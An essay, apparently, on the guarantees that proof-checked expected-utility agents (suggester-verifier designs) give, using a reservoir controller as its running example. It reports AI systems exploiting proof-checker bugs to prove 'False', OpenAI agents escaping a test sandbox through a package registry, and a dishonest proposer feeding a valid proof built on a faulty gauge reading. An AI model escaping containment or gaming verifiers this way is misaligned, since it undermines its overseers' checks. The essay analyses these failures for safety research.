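# What a proof of expected utility relative to a world model guarantees

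## Agents that act only on checked proofs

Researchers in AI safety have proposed agents that take an action only after a computer has checked a proof about the action's expected utility, which is roughly how well the action turns out on average. The proof must show that this average exceeds a fixed bound or at least matches the average for some default action. If no valid proof is found, the agent takes the default action. The averages come from a mathematical model of the world, and the proof does not show that the model is right. The idea is appealing because powerful, poorly understood software can search for good plans while a short, well-understood program decides which plans go ahead.

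### Expected utility, world models and priors

For example, an automatic controller might operate a reservoir's only gate. After heavy rain, it can either hold the gate shut or release water into the river below. Holding has a certain utility of 0. A release that goes well makes room for the next storm and has a utility of +1. But the extra water may break a levee downstream and flood a town, which has a utility of -1,000.

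A utility is a number for how good an outcome is, and somebody has to choose it. Here the choice amounts to a judgement that the drop from holding to a flood is a thousand times the size of the gain from holding to a successful release. The expected utility of an action, by the standard definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the probability of that outcome given the action:

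$$EU(a) = \sum_x P_a(x)\,U(x)$$

In this formula *x* runs over the outcomes, *U(x)* is the utility of an outcome, and *P<sub>a</sub>(x)* is its probability if the agent takes action *a*.

The probabilities come from a world model, a mathematical description that gives, for each action, the probabilities of its outcomes. In the controller's world model a release breaks the levee with probability 0.0001, or once in ten thousand releases. The expected utility of releasing is then

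0.9999 × 1 + 0.0001 × (-1,000) = 0.9999 - 0.1 = 0.8999.

Holding is worth 0, so within this model releasing is clearly better.

Often nobody is sure which world model to use. An engineer might have one model in which the levee is sound and another in which burrowing animals have weakened it. A prior assigns a probability to each model before anyone considers the evidence at hand. Averaging the models' chances of failure, weighted by those probabilities, gives a single chance of failure, and the rest of the calculation is the same as before.

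Priors can be much broader than this. Solomonoff's 1964 theory of induction covers every environment that a computer program could generate and gives simpler ones more weight. Soares and Fallenstein discuss the theory in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They treat it as one set of answers to questions that anyone evaluating an agent has to settle: which possible worlds to include, what distribution over them to use, and how to turn a given world model into a score. They find Solomonoff's answers insightful for a simplified setting in which the agent stands outside the world and only predicts it, but they list the questions as open problems for an agent that is part of the world.

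### Formal proofs and the programs that check them

Mathematicians usually skip routine steps in their proofs and rely on the reader's training to fill them in, but a formal proof includes every step. Hales (2008), in *Formal Proof*, defines it as a proof in which every inference has been checked back to the axioms. Harrison (2008) describes the feature that matters most for an agent, which is that a mechanical procedure can establish whether the proof is correct, because the proof is written in an artificial language that permits only a fixed set of steps.

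A proof checker is a program that takes a statement and an alleged proof and accepts or rejects the proof. It can be built on only a few rules and axioms. HOL Light, which Hales describes, has ten rules of inference, three mathematical axioms, and a mechanism for adding definitions.

Checking a proof can be far easier than finding it, as a recent case shows. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model, Claude. The proof was roughly 17 million lines long, too long for any human to read, and was written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify mathematical arguments. A day later, according to the Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, the non-profit that develops Lean had run the code through its checker and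 announced full confidence in the result. People could accept the proof without judging how reliable Claude is, but they had to trust Lean's kernel, the small section of code that does the checking. Programmers have written versions of that kernel in several languages, so that a bug in one is unlikely to recur in the others.

### The suggester-verifier design

In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) build an agent that separates finding from checking in this way. They used it to study the logical problems that arise when an agent reasons about later versions of itself, according to the abstract in MIRI's *New paper* (2014). The agent is also interesting in its own right. It has two parts, which they call the suggester and the verifier, or in plainer words, the proposer and the checker.

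In this deliberately simple setting, the agent makes one observation, *o*, and then takes one action, *a*. For the reservoir, *o* might be tonight's water level and the rain forecast. Before the agent runs, its builders supply a fallback policy, which assigns a default action to every possible observation. The reservoir controller's fallback is to hold the gate. The builders also supply a definition of *EU(o, a)*, the expected utility of taking action *a* after observing *o*.

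1. The proposer receives *o*. It returns either an error or an action *a* together with a formal proof that *EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, fallback)*, where the fallback is the default action for *o*.
2. The checker tests whether the proof is valid and proves exactly that inequality.
3. If the proof passes, the agent takes *a*. If it fails, or if the proposer returned an error, the agent takes the fallback action.

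*Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning* (Kumar and Fallenstein, 2017) gives the whole procedure in three lines of pseudocode. The inequality in the first step is the target theorem, which must be proved before the agent may depart from its default.

On the rainy night, the proposer returns "release" with a few lines of arithmetic proving that 0.8999 ≥ 0. The checker accepts the proof and the gate opens. The proved value of releasing is 0.8999 and the fallback is worth 0, so releasing beats the fallback by 0.8999.

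Realistic cases would need longer proofs, but not necessarily longer calculations. A proof can show which of two actions has the higher expected utility without calculating either value. *EU* only needs a definition in the language of set theory, and Fallenstein and Soares do not assume that the agent ever evaluates it for a particular observation and action.

Fallenstein and Soares let *EU* take values between 0 and 1, while the reservoir's utilities run from -1,000 to +1. Adding 1,000 to every utility and dividing by 1,001 converts them to the paper's scale. A flood then has utility 0 and a successful release has utility 1, while the expected utility is about 0.9990 for holding and 0.9999 for deciding to release. The conversion shrinks every difference by the same factor, so the margin is only about 0.0009, but releasing still has the higher expected utility. As the Stanford Encyclopedia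 of Philosophy explains, multiplying all utilities by a positive number and adding a constant never changes which action has the higher expected utility.

Other changes of scale can change which action is best. The encyclopedia gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. If the utilities are 5 for carrying it, 0 for getting wet and 10 for walking dry without it, carrying it has the higher expected utility, 5 against 4. If they are instead 4, 2 and 8, which keeps the same order, leaving it at home has the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4. The best action therefore depends on the sizes of the gaps between utilities, and a proof about expected utility assumes whatever sizes the builders wrote down.

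*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a very similar design, in which a program rewrites its own code once it has found a proof that the rewrite has higher utility than carrying on unchanged.

### Why the proposer need not be trustworthy

The proposer can be a large neural network whose workings nobody understands, because it has no direct control over the gate. If it returns gibberish, or a persuasive argument with one bad step, the proof fails and the gate stays shut. If it returns a valid proof for a mediocre action, the agent takes that action, which in the model is still at least as good as holding. A poor proposer can therefore make the agent miss opportunities, but within the model it cannot leave the agent worse off than the fallback would.

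Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, likewise point out that when AI systems write programs and proofs, each check of a candidate proof ends within a number of steps that we can bound in advance. The result is the same whether the candidate came from a sound method or a lucky guess.

It matters who writes the theorem's statement, because a proposer free to choose it could supply a valid proof of the wrong theorem. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in The Lean Language Reference, groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with deliberate attempts to mislead. For high-risk cases, it recommends that the user write the statement in a trusted environment. A separate tool then builds the submitted proof in a sandbox and confirms that it proves the same statement. The suggester-verifier design guards against the wrong theorem by fixing the form of the target theorem, so the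 proposer picks the action and the proof but cannot change the definition of *EU*.

*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes a similar approach in software engineering, in which AI agents build verified checkers for the output of automated solvers, and no agent or solver is trusted by default. Users must still trust the checking kernels, compilers, a few parsers and the specifications, and the paper recommends that people now focus their attention on the specifications. For an agent that acts on proofs about expected utility, the specification is the definition of *EU*.

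The rest of the safety case depends on the fallback. Fallenstein and Soares borrow a phrase from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who wanted an AI that is "probably beneficial and almost certainly not destructive". The proposer is meant to make the agent beneficial, while a cautious fallback keeps it from being destructive. They suggest starting with a fallback of doing nothing, which is at least unlikely to destroy the world. That advice fits a reservoir slightly awkwardly, because water will go over the dam if the gate stays shut through a wet enough month. The example avoids this difficulty by stipulating that holding is worth 0 for certain.

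### What the checked theorem is about

Two remarks that Fallenstein and Soares make in passing determine how much the design can deliver.

The function *EU* contains "essentially all of our agent's model of the environment". The controller's figure of 0.0001 is therefore part of the definition of *EU*. The proof takes the figure as given, just as a proof in arithmetic takes the definition of the number two as given, and the checker never compares it with an actual levee. The proofs in Schmidhuber's machine also start from assumptions about the environment, which its builders write into its axioms. These may be as weak as the assumption that the environment follows some computable probability distribution, or as strong as a complete prediction of everything the environment will do.

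Proving results about a model instead of the world itself does no harm in some worlds, such as Botworld, a simulated grid on which robots build, inspect and reprogram one another. Kumar and Fallenstein set out to implement a suggester-verifier agent there. They estimated that a self-improving agent of this kind would take about four person-years, on top of more than 25 that had gone into the underlying tools. The proposer's proofs have to include, among other definitions, an internal copy of Botworld and a utility function on its games. A proof about that copy is as good as a proof about Botworld, because Botworld consists entirely of its formal rules. We have no such complete set of rules for a river, so a proof about a model of a river may not hold for the river itself.

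Fallenstein and Soares acknowledge that it is unrealistic to assume an agent reasons about its environment through formal logic, and that logic is not a good tool for reasoning about the physical world. They defend the assumption as a starting point, partly because logic is a natural tool for reasoning about the source code of an agent's future versions, which is what they wanted to study.

The guarantee that the agent does at least as well as its fallback also depends on trusting the formal theory *T* and the proof checker. The agent either takes the fallback action, and does exactly as well, or takes an action that *T* proves is at least as good. The second case requires trust in *T*, and Fallenstein and Soares say that the design is good only "as long as we believe that the theorems of T are actually true". Their example of such a theory is ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. The checker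 must also work correctly, and checkers do have faults. In July 2026, The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) announced the repair of a kernel bug through which a malicious program could get any theorem accepted.

I would not weigh these two remarks equally.

Hardly anyone doubts ZFC for sums like the reservoir's, and a second, independently written checker can catch many of the faults in the first. No comparable procedure exists for checking the figure of 0.0001. Kang and Kim explain that mathematical definitions determine whether a string of symbols is a proof of a given sentence, whereas a true probability depends on the world. A machine can check that a probability follows from the recorded data and the assumptions, but whether these represent the world correctly is, in their words, "a question of another kind".

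The general form of the result is now easy to write down. Let *M* be the world model, and let *EU<sub>M</sub>* be expected utility computed with its probabilities. The checker certifies that

$$EU_M(a) \geq EU_M(\text{fallback}),$$

or, in designs that use a fixed bound *b*, that *EU<sub>M</sub>(a) ≥ b*. This is a plain mathematical fact with no "if" in it. The "if" comes in when somebody opens a real gate on the strength of it, and what that person has is a conditional guarantee: if the world is as *M* describes, the action's expected utility is at least the fallback's, or at least *b*. The accuracy of *M* is one premise among several. Some later proposals, under the name of guaranteed safe AI, weaken it by asking for a bound that holds across a whole set of models.

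Suppose that the levee actually breaks in one release out of 500, a probability of 0.002 rather than the model's 0.0001. The true expected utility of releasing is then 0.998 - 2 = -1.002, so the controller should have held the gate. The proof that the checker accepted is still valid, and 0.8999 is still the correct value inside the model. Whoever decides whether such a controller may run therefore needs to know both whether its proofs are valid and how much a valid proof about the model should count for when the model may be wrong.

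## Listing what the theorem assumes

On the rainy night the controller opened the gate because of a one-line theorem:

$$EU(o, \text{release}) \geq EU(o, \text{hold})$$

For the checker this is a relation between symbols, and *o*, "release" and *EU* have no meaning beyond their definitions. For the people in the town they had better mean a good deal more. One way to read such a theorem is to take it symbol by symbol and ask what each one must match outside the computer. For the reservoir, this gives five premises:

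1. The proof system proves only truths, and the checker accepts only correct proofs.
2. The utility function scores what people care about, in the right proportions.
3. The model's probabilities are the true ones, so a release really does break the levee once in ten thousand times.
4. The observation *o* corresponds to the actual state of the river.
5. The gate carries out the action that "release" stands for in the model.

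The levee that breaks once in 500 releases violates the premise that the model's probabilities are correct. The other premises can fail just as badly even when that one holds.

The theorem takes the utilities as given. With a flood at -1,000, releasing is worth 0.8999. If the townspeople would put a flood at -20,000, releasing is worth 0.9999 - 2 = -1.0001 and the gate should stay shut. Keeping it shut becomes the better choice once a flood is worse than -9,999. A utility function can also leave something out. The model has only two outcomes for a release, "levee holds" and "levee breaks". If the rising water sometimes drowns anglers on the gravel banks below the dam, a night when an angler drowns but the levee holds still scores +1.

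The observation can also be wrong. Suppose the figure of 0.0001 applies when the river below the dam is low, and the same model correctly gives 0.01 when the river is high. Tonight the river is high, but driftwood has jammed the gauge at yesterday's low reading. The controller therefore uses 0.0001 and proves, correctly, that releasing is worth 0.8999 when the river is low. With the river high, releasing is actually worth 0.99 - 10 = -9.01.

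In the theorem, the action "release" might mean opening the gate a quarter of the way. If a faulty motor opens it fully, the theorem doesn't cover what happened. Holding needs the same scrutiny because the inequality compares it with releasing. If the shut gate leaks badly, holding, the fallback, may not be worth 0.

Kang and Kim give a similar list for proofs that a program never does some forbidden thing. They argue that an accepted proof guarantees real safety only if the verifier is sound, the formal theory is consistent, the mathematical definitions capture what people mean by safety, and the "schema" fits the deployed system. The schema fixes which fact in the world each symbol of the model represents, so for the reservoir it would cover the gauge and the gate motor. The proof itself does not establish any of these four conditions.

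Their example of a bad schema is the isolated test environment from which OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026. The engineers' tests treated a package registry as a channel for fetching software, but the registry could also send requests to other servers. A safety proof about the tests' model of the environment would have been valid, but the agents would still have escaped.

Kang and Kim's list does not include probabilities, because proving that no run of a program breaks a rule does not require them. A theorem about expected utility needs them as an extra premise.

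### What checking removes

Checking does deal with faulty reasoning and dishonest arguments, since a correct checker rejects a bad proof whatever the proposer's competence or motives.

This shifts the worry about dishonest arguments to the checker, a program that a capable proposer can attack. Kang and Kim report that a recent version of Lean fixed three faults that AI systems had found in adversarial testing. An OpenAI agent had used one of them to prove "False" in two separate ways, and every other statement follows from "False".

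The proof also assumes that the formal theory is consistent. Gödel proved that no consistent theory with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency, so this assumption can't be fully eliminated. But every proof in the theory shares it, and mathematicians have studied it for a century and given it more attention than the levee has had.

A dishonest proposer can still exploit a faulty assumption. If it knows that the gauge is stuck, it can submit a valid proof that treats the river as low, and the checker will accept it. A formal proof lists every definition and rule it uses, so an investigator can later search the list for the faulty one, but the gate will already have opened.

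### Valid proofs of the wrong theorem

A proof can also mislead when everybody has the facts about the river right, because the statement being proved can be wrong. In *The Limits of Correctness*, the computer scientist Smith (1985) imagines a programmer who wants to split a number *C* into factors. The specification is that the program must return numbers *A* and *B* such that *A × B = C*. The programmer proves that the program meets it, enters 14 expecting 2 and 7, and gets 1 and 14. Nobody had thought to exclude 1, and after the programmer does so, the program may still return -1 and -14.

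In the extreme case, the statement is vacuous, meaning that it is true whatever the program does. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports an example in Chapar, a data store that runs on several machines and comes with machine-checked proofs. One of Chapar's sample applications uploads a photo and then a post announcing it, and includes a check meant to ensure that anyone who can see the post can also see the photo. The check should have tested the photo. Instead, it tested whether the post was non-empty, at a point the program reached only if the post was non-empty, so it could never fail.

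The reservoir's builders could make the same mistake in the code that assembles the target theorem. If the code puts the proposed action on both sides of the inequality, the proposer has to prove *EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, a)*. The proof takes one step and works for every action, including fully opening the gate during a flood.

Contradictory assumptions are worse, because they make everything provable. Suppose the builders describe the levee with axioms, and someone enters 0.0001 for the chance that it breaks and 0.999 for the chance that it doesn't. These add up to 0.9991 instead of 1. Together with the ordinary rules of probability, the axioms then imply that 0.9991 = 1, so a proposer can prove that releasing beats holding, and also the opposite. This is a good reason to *define* *EU* within an existing theory, as the suggester-verifier design does, instead of adding axioms about the world. A proper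 definition cannot make a consistent theory contradictory, even if it is wrong about the levee.

Fonseca and colleagues suggest checking for defective statements by negative testing, which means deliberately breaking the program and confirming that the verification fails. For the controller, the tester could ask for a proof that some plainly terrible action beats holding. If the proposer finds such a proof, the statement or the model needs repair. If it finds none, that is mildly reassuring, though it may have missed one.

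### A proof that makes itself true

Another problem, from decision theory, affects agents that choose by proving sentences of the form "if I do this, the utility will be that". In formal logic, such a sentence is false only when the "if" part is true and the "then" part is false. So if an agent never releases water, every sentence beginning "if the agent releases water" is true, whatever utility it states.

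*An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* shows how this can lead to a bad decision. UDT is updateless decision theory, and the agents here treat their own choice as the output of a program they can prove theorems about. In the example, action 1 gives utility 5 and any other action gives utility 10. The agent receives a proof from a separate program, as in the suggester-verifier design. It takes action *a* if the proof is valid and shows, for some number *u*, that the utility is *u* if the agent takes *a* and at most *u* if it does not. This rule looks safe because the proof seems to show that no other action is better than *a*.

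Let *X* be the statement "if the agent takes action 1, the utility is 5, and if it does not, the utility is at most 5". The proposer searches all possible proofs for a proof of *X* and hands it over if it finds one. A standard trick for writing self-referring programs lets *X* and the proposer refer to each other.

1. Suppose that *X* has a proof. The proposer finds it, the agent checks it, and the agent takes action 1.
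2. The utility is then 5, so the first half of *X* is true. The second half is also true, because its "if" part is false. So if *X* is provable, *X* is true.
3. The proof system can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves the sentence "if *X* is provable, then *X*".
4. Löb's theorem applies to any such system: if it proves "if *X* is provable, then *X*", it also proves *X*.
5. So a proof of *X* exists. The proposer finds it, and the agent collects 5 when it could have had 10.

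The reasoning here is valid, and the agent's description of its environment is accurate. The part of *X* about the other actions is true because the agent never takes any of them, but it is a terrible basis for choosing an action.

The proposer in this example is malicious, but one without bad intent could find the same proof by accident. Suppose working out the payoff of 10 takes a long calculation. A non-spurious proof that the other action is better has to include that calculation, while the spurious proof can skip it. A proposer that tries the actions with shorter proofs first may therefore find the spurious one.

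Suppose the reservoir controller has this design and its model correctly assigns a release an expected utility of -1.002, as in the example where the levee breaks once in 500 releases. By the same argument, a proposer can obtain a valid proof that releasing yields -1.002 and that not releasing yields at most -1.002. The controller then opens the gate, even though its own model assigns holding the water an expected utility of 0.

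The suggester-verifier design avoids the trap because its target theorem contains no "if the agent does this". *EU* is a function of an observation and an action, and its definition does not mention which action the agent actually takes. Its value for "hold" is 0 whether or not the gate opens. With the weak levee, the proposer would have to prove that -1.002 ≥ 0, which is false even if the gate opens.

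But somebody still has to specify what would happen under the actions that the agent does not take, and the right specification is not always obvious. Suppose that an identical controller with identical readings operates a second dam on another arm of the river, so that whenever one releases, so does the other. One release breaks the levee with probability 0.0001, and two at once break it with probability 0.05. If the builders calculate the value of releasing with the other gate held shut, they get 0.8999. If they let the other gate open as well, they get 0.95 - 50 = -49.05. Both calculations use the same correct facts about the levee, but they rest on different interpretations of what it means to suppose that this controller releases. The builders adopt one of these interpretations when they define *EU*, perhaps without noticing, and decision theorists disagree about which is right in such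 cases.

### Are the proofs about the world at all?

On October 5, 1960, the American missile-warning station at Thule, in Greenland, reported a large number of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. In fact, the moon had risen and was reflecting the radar signals. Nobody launched a counter-attack, partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. Smith argues that a proof that the warning system was correct would not have prevented the alarm.

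His reason is that a proof of program correctness compares two descriptions, the program and a specification of what it should do, which are both written in terms of the same model of the world. If the model leaves out the moon, the specification will too, and the proof will still succeed. Smith thinks computer scientists should call the result "relative consistency" instead of "correctness".

Smith did not blame the designers for using a simplified model, since nobody can calculate with everything at once. But an action takes place in the world with all its details. When the gate opens, the water runs into the actual river, with its anglers and burrowing animals. Model theory, a branch of logic, deals with the relation between descriptions and models. Smith knew of no theory of the relation between models and the world, and he thought it an open question whether a formal one is possible.

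*Program Verification* (Fetzer, 1988) distinguishes algorithms, which are logical structures that people can prove things about, from programs running on machines, which are physical causes. It argues that a completely reliable, general method of guaranteeing the performance of running programs "is not even a theoretical possibility".

In a letter titled *Editorial Process Verification*, Ardis, Basili and eight other researchers (1989) called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous". They argued that he had attacked a straw man, because people who verify programs do not promise an absolute guarantee about what the hardware will do. Fetzer replied that the computer scientists Hoare and Dijkstra had promised just that, if not in those words. He also denied having called verification useless, and said he objected to people pursuing it in the false belief that it could guarantee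 performance.

In *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), the logician Barwise tried to sort out the quarrel and quoted Hoare's claim that one can deduce all the consequences of executing a program from its text. A reader then pointed out that the quotation left out Hoare's words "in any given environment". Barwise replied that the missing words didn't solve the problem, since "environment" can mean either the machine's physical surroundings or a mathematical model of them.

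Bevier, Smith and Young (a different Smith), whose letter Barwise summarises, replied that the gap between a physical logic gate and the mathematical function it computes is too small to matter, and that denying any connection between the two would mean denying that physics is possible. Dobson and Randell took a proof to be evidence that a program contains no errors of certain kinds. Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, briefly refutes the claim that nobody can verify a real program. If the specification is logically equivalent to "true", one step of logic proves that the program meets it. This refutation works, but the theorem is vacuous, so it gives little assurance to people whose safety depends on the program.

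Barwise's own view seems the most useful for judging the controller. He thinks that the theorems are about models, and he calls confusing a model with the thing modelled the "Fallacy of Identification". All applied mathematics has this limitation, yet engineers use it to build bridges that stay up. How much a proof tells us about the real system depends on how well the particular model fits. Engineers build computers to behave like their mathematical descriptions, so those descriptions fit well. A computer's surroundings and users are much harder to describe, and Barwise warns that unanticipated situations are a constant danger in systems such as air traffic control. On this view, Fetzer was right that a proof never yields certainty about a physical machine, but that uncertainty is a small part of the problem. We can be fairly confident in a proof about the controller's processor, but only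 as confident in a proof about the levee as we are in the model of the levee.

Nancy Leveson, who works on software safety, was one of the ten people who signed the letter against Fetzer. In a much later column, which the blogger egdaylight quotes, she wrote that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models", and that virtually all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements. Smith made the first point in 1985 in nearly the same words.

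### Where verified software went wrong

The study that found the faulty check in Chapar gives some evidence of how premises fail in practice. Fonseca and colleagues examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems with machine-checked proofs, and found 16 bugs. Each system keeps copies of data on several computers and has to keep the copies in agreement, which is notoriously hard to program.

| Where the bugs lay | Bugs | Nearest equivalent for the reservoir |
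|---|---|---|
| Code linking the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | Gauge and gate motor |
| Verification tools | 3 | Proof checker |
| Specifications | 2 | Target theorem |
| Verified protocols | 0 | Arithmetic in the proof |

The team spent more than eight months looking for mistakes in the protocols, the rules by which the computers reach agreement, and found none. That is impressive, because mature systems without proofs had many mistakes of this kind. The proofs worked as intended, and the problems came from the assumptions the proofs relied on.

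Most of the 11 bugs in the linking code came from ordinary wrong assumptions about networks and disks. Verdi's server relied on the operating system to deliver each client request in one piece, and it crashed when only part of a request arrived. Verdi also destroyed its old backup before it had safely written the new one, so a crash at the wrong moment lost data. Two of the three tool bugs could let incorrect programs pass verification.

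One of the specification bugs concerned duplicate requests, which are common on networks. IronFleet's program discarded duplicates, but its specification did not require this. The team disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and did not consider the feature part of what they had promised. That is reasonable, but a user who assumed they had promised it would have gotten wrong results despite the valid proof.

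The study covered three research prototypes, and 16 bugs are too few to estimate proportions precisely. The team also focused on source code and specifications, so it may have missed faults elsewhere, such as in the operating system.

Verification now takes much less work than it did, because AI can write the proofs. In a joint project with Theorem, a verification firm, Anthropic used Claude to prove that 239 entry points in 123 open-source libraries will not crash under stated conditions, according to *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a Russian-language news report from РБК-Украина. Claude turned existing fuzz tests, which run a program on generated inputs, into mathematical specifications. It then wrote proofs, which a separate program called Rocq checked. The work exposed bugs that testers had missed for years. One, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than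 two gigabytes of memory.

The proofs are about compiled machine code, so unlike proofs about source code, they don't assume that the compiler is correct. Anthropic stresses that each guarantee covers only the properties, inputs and assumptions written into its proof. A proof that a library never crashes, for example, doesn't show that it returns the right answer. The proofs also assume that the programs are single-threaded and run on a RISC-V processor under a model of Linux. Verdi's developers were wrong about what an operating system does when a program reads from the network or writes to a disk, which is the kind of behavior such a model has to describe.

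Anthropic was similarly frank in November 2026 about FlashProve, a prototype that produces cryptographic proof that a particular language model wrote a particular reply. FlashProve exists as a paper, a protocol written in Lean, and the code that runs. The team has proved in Lean that the protocol is sound, but Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that Anthropic does not promise that the three versions agree. Someone has to read the Lean statements by hand to check whether they do.

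## Reading a guarantee that averages over a prior

The controller's probability of 0.0001 for a broken levee can also be an average over two models, one in which the levee is sound and one in which burrowing animals have weakened it. Suppose the sound levee never breaks and the weak one breaks in one release in a hundred. The builders' prior gives the sound levee a probability of 0.99 and the weak levee 0.01.

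Releasing is worth +1 if the levee is sound. If it is weak, releasing is worth 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (-1,000) = -9.01. The average over the prior is

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (-9.01) = 0.8999.

This is the number that the single model gave, so the proposer can prove the same target theorem as before. In general, if *w(h)* is the prior probability of a hypothesis *h*, the theorem is about the sum

$$EU_{\text{prior}}(a) = \sum_h w(h)\,EU_h(a).$$

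A lower bound on the sum need not be a lower bound on every value *EU<sub>h</sub>(a)* that goes into it. In the levee example, the proved value of releasing is 0.8999, but releasing is worth slightly more than that if the levee is sound and is a terrible idea if the levee is weak.

The single model and the prior give the same chance of a flood from one release, but different chances of at least one flood over many releases. Suppose there are a thousand releases, and after each one engineers repair any break and leave the levee as strong or as weak as it was. The expected number of floods is 0.1 in both cases. The chance of at least one flood is about 9.5% in the single model but only about 1% under the prior. If the levee is weak, however, the town should expect ten floods.

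### What "the real expected utility" could mean

When the model gives a single number, it is easy to say that the true number is different, but with a prior it is less obvious what the true number is. Van Fraassen (1983), in *Calibration*, distinguishes two uses of the language of probability. When a physical theory gives the probability of an event, we take this as an objective fact and expect frequencies to reflect it. But we also use probabilities to express opinions. The prior contains both kinds. The 1% of releases in which a weak levee breaks is supposed to be a fact about weak levees, while the 1% probability that this levee is weak is an opinion, since the animals have either dug their burrows or not.

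If "real" refers to objective chance, the real expected utility of releasing is +1 or -9.01. But it is unclear how much of the situation to hold fixed. Someone who knew the position of every burrow might be able to predict with certainty whether tonight's release will break the levee. The chance of a break would then be 0 or 1, and the real value +1 or -1,000. Dawid (1982) raises a similar doubt about the "true" probability of rain in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*. One proposal was to count how often it rains on all the days that are identical in every relevant respect. Dawid doubts that anyone could do this in practice, or that different forecasters would choose the same days.

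If "real" means a long-run average, the answer depends on which releases one averages over. Suppose a manufacturer installs the controller at 10,000 reservoirs, and 1% of them have weak levees. The average over one release at each reservoir is about 0.8999, and the manufacturer can fairly call the theorem accurate. Over many releases at a single reservoir, the average approaches +1, or -9.01 if the levees are weak.

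A third possibility is the expectation of a better-informed judge, such as an engineer who has checked the levee for burrows. The engineer's figure will be +1 or -9.01. Someone who accepts the builders' prior can consistently accept 0.8999 while being sure that the engineer's figure will differ.

To calculate the loss from using a wrong model, we need a second set of probabilities for the same outcomes that doesn't depend on the model. Objective chance is the most convenient choice. In this case, it is the chance that this particular levee breaks, given the river level and any other conditions in the model. Anyone who distrusts objective chances can use the engineer's probabilities instead, and the arithmetic stays the same. The manufacturer's average is unsuitable because it can be exactly right even when the levee above this town is weak.

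### Certainty about one's own forecasts

It would be reassuring to have a theorem that the prior's forecasts are accurate. Dawid proved something that looks like one.

A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, it rains on about 30% of the days for which the forecast was 30%. Dawid's forecaster announces a probability of rain for the next day, sees what happens, and continues. All the forecasts come from one probability distribution, Π, which obeys the laws of probability but is otherwise arbitrary. Somebody then selects an endless series of test days, using any rule that relies only on information available before each day's weather. Let *p<sub>k</sub>* be the proportion of test days up to day *k* on which it rained, and *f<sub>k</sub>* the average forecast for those days. Then

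$$p_k - f_k \to 0 \quad \text{with } \Pi\text{-probability } 1.$$

The proof treats each forecast as a bet. Rain counts as 1 and no rain as 0, and the gain on a test day is the outcome minus the forecast. By the forecaster's own probabilities, every bet is fair, whatever has happened before. The proof then divides the gain on the *n*th test day by *n* and keeps a running total. Because the bets are fair, the variance of this total never exceeds ¼ × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ...), or about 0.41. A running total of fair bets with bounded variance converges, and a standard lemma then shows that the plain average of the gains approaches zero.

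Every step of the proof uses only the forecaster's own probabilities, not facts about rain. In a comment printed with Dawid's paper, the statistician Joseph Kadane mentions a person who is sure it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day. These beliefs are coherent, meaning they obey the laws of probability, so by the theorem this person is certain of being well calibrated. The reservoir's proposer could likewise supply a formal proof that the controller's forecasts are calibrated with probability one. The checker would be right to accept the proof, but the town would learn nothing from it, because the same proof works for every prior.

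*A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) found that forecasters who don't see the outcomes can expect to be calibrated on a set of similar events only if they consider the events independent. Under the two-levee prior, breaks are not independent. A controller that never learns what its releases did will forecast 0.0001 every time, though by its own prior the long-run frequency of breaks is either 0 or 0.01.

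Dawid found his own theorem disturbing. Real forecasters are rarely well calibrated, yet a coherent one must give miscalibration a probability of zero, however bad the record gets. He wondered whether some coherent distribution could avoid the problem by taking its past calibration into account, and Oakes (1985) proved in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* that none can. Dawid advised treating one's own distribution like a medical diagnosis program, using it while it seems to work and changing it when its predictions clearly conflict with reality. This is good advice for a reservoir controller too, but the controller's prior gives no reason to follow it, so its operators have to decide in advance what record would make them switch it off.

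### Belot's charge of arrogance

In *Bayesian Orgulity* ("orgulity" is an old word for pride), Belot (2013) argues that Bayesians are also too sure that they will eventually learn the truth, which is a more ambitious goal than calibration. His agent sees an endless sequence of 0s and 1s, one digit at a time, and tries to determine whether it is the binary expansion of a rational number. Such an expansion repeats the same block forever from some point on. By a standard theorem, the agent's prior gives probability 1 to success, which means that its probability for the hypothesis approaches 1 if the hypothesis is true and 0 if it is false. *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity* calls the set of sequences on which the agent does not succeed the "failure set". The agent gives this set probability 0, but Belot shows that by another standard it can contain nearly every sequence.

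An agent is open-minded if, whatever it has seen so far, some further digits would raise its probability for the hypothesis above one half and others would lower it below one half. An adversary can keep such an agent from settling on the truth by alternating forever between the two kinds of digits.

Any finite string of digits can be the start of one of these sequences. For each *n*, the sequences on which the agent's probability rises above one half at some point after the *n*th digit form a set that is open (a finite number of digits is enough to put a sequence in it) and dense (every finite string has a continuation in it). The same is true of the sequences on which the probability falls below one half at some point after the *n*th digit. The agent fails on every sequence that belongs to all of these sets, and those sequences form a residual set, which is the topological counterpart of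 "nearly all".

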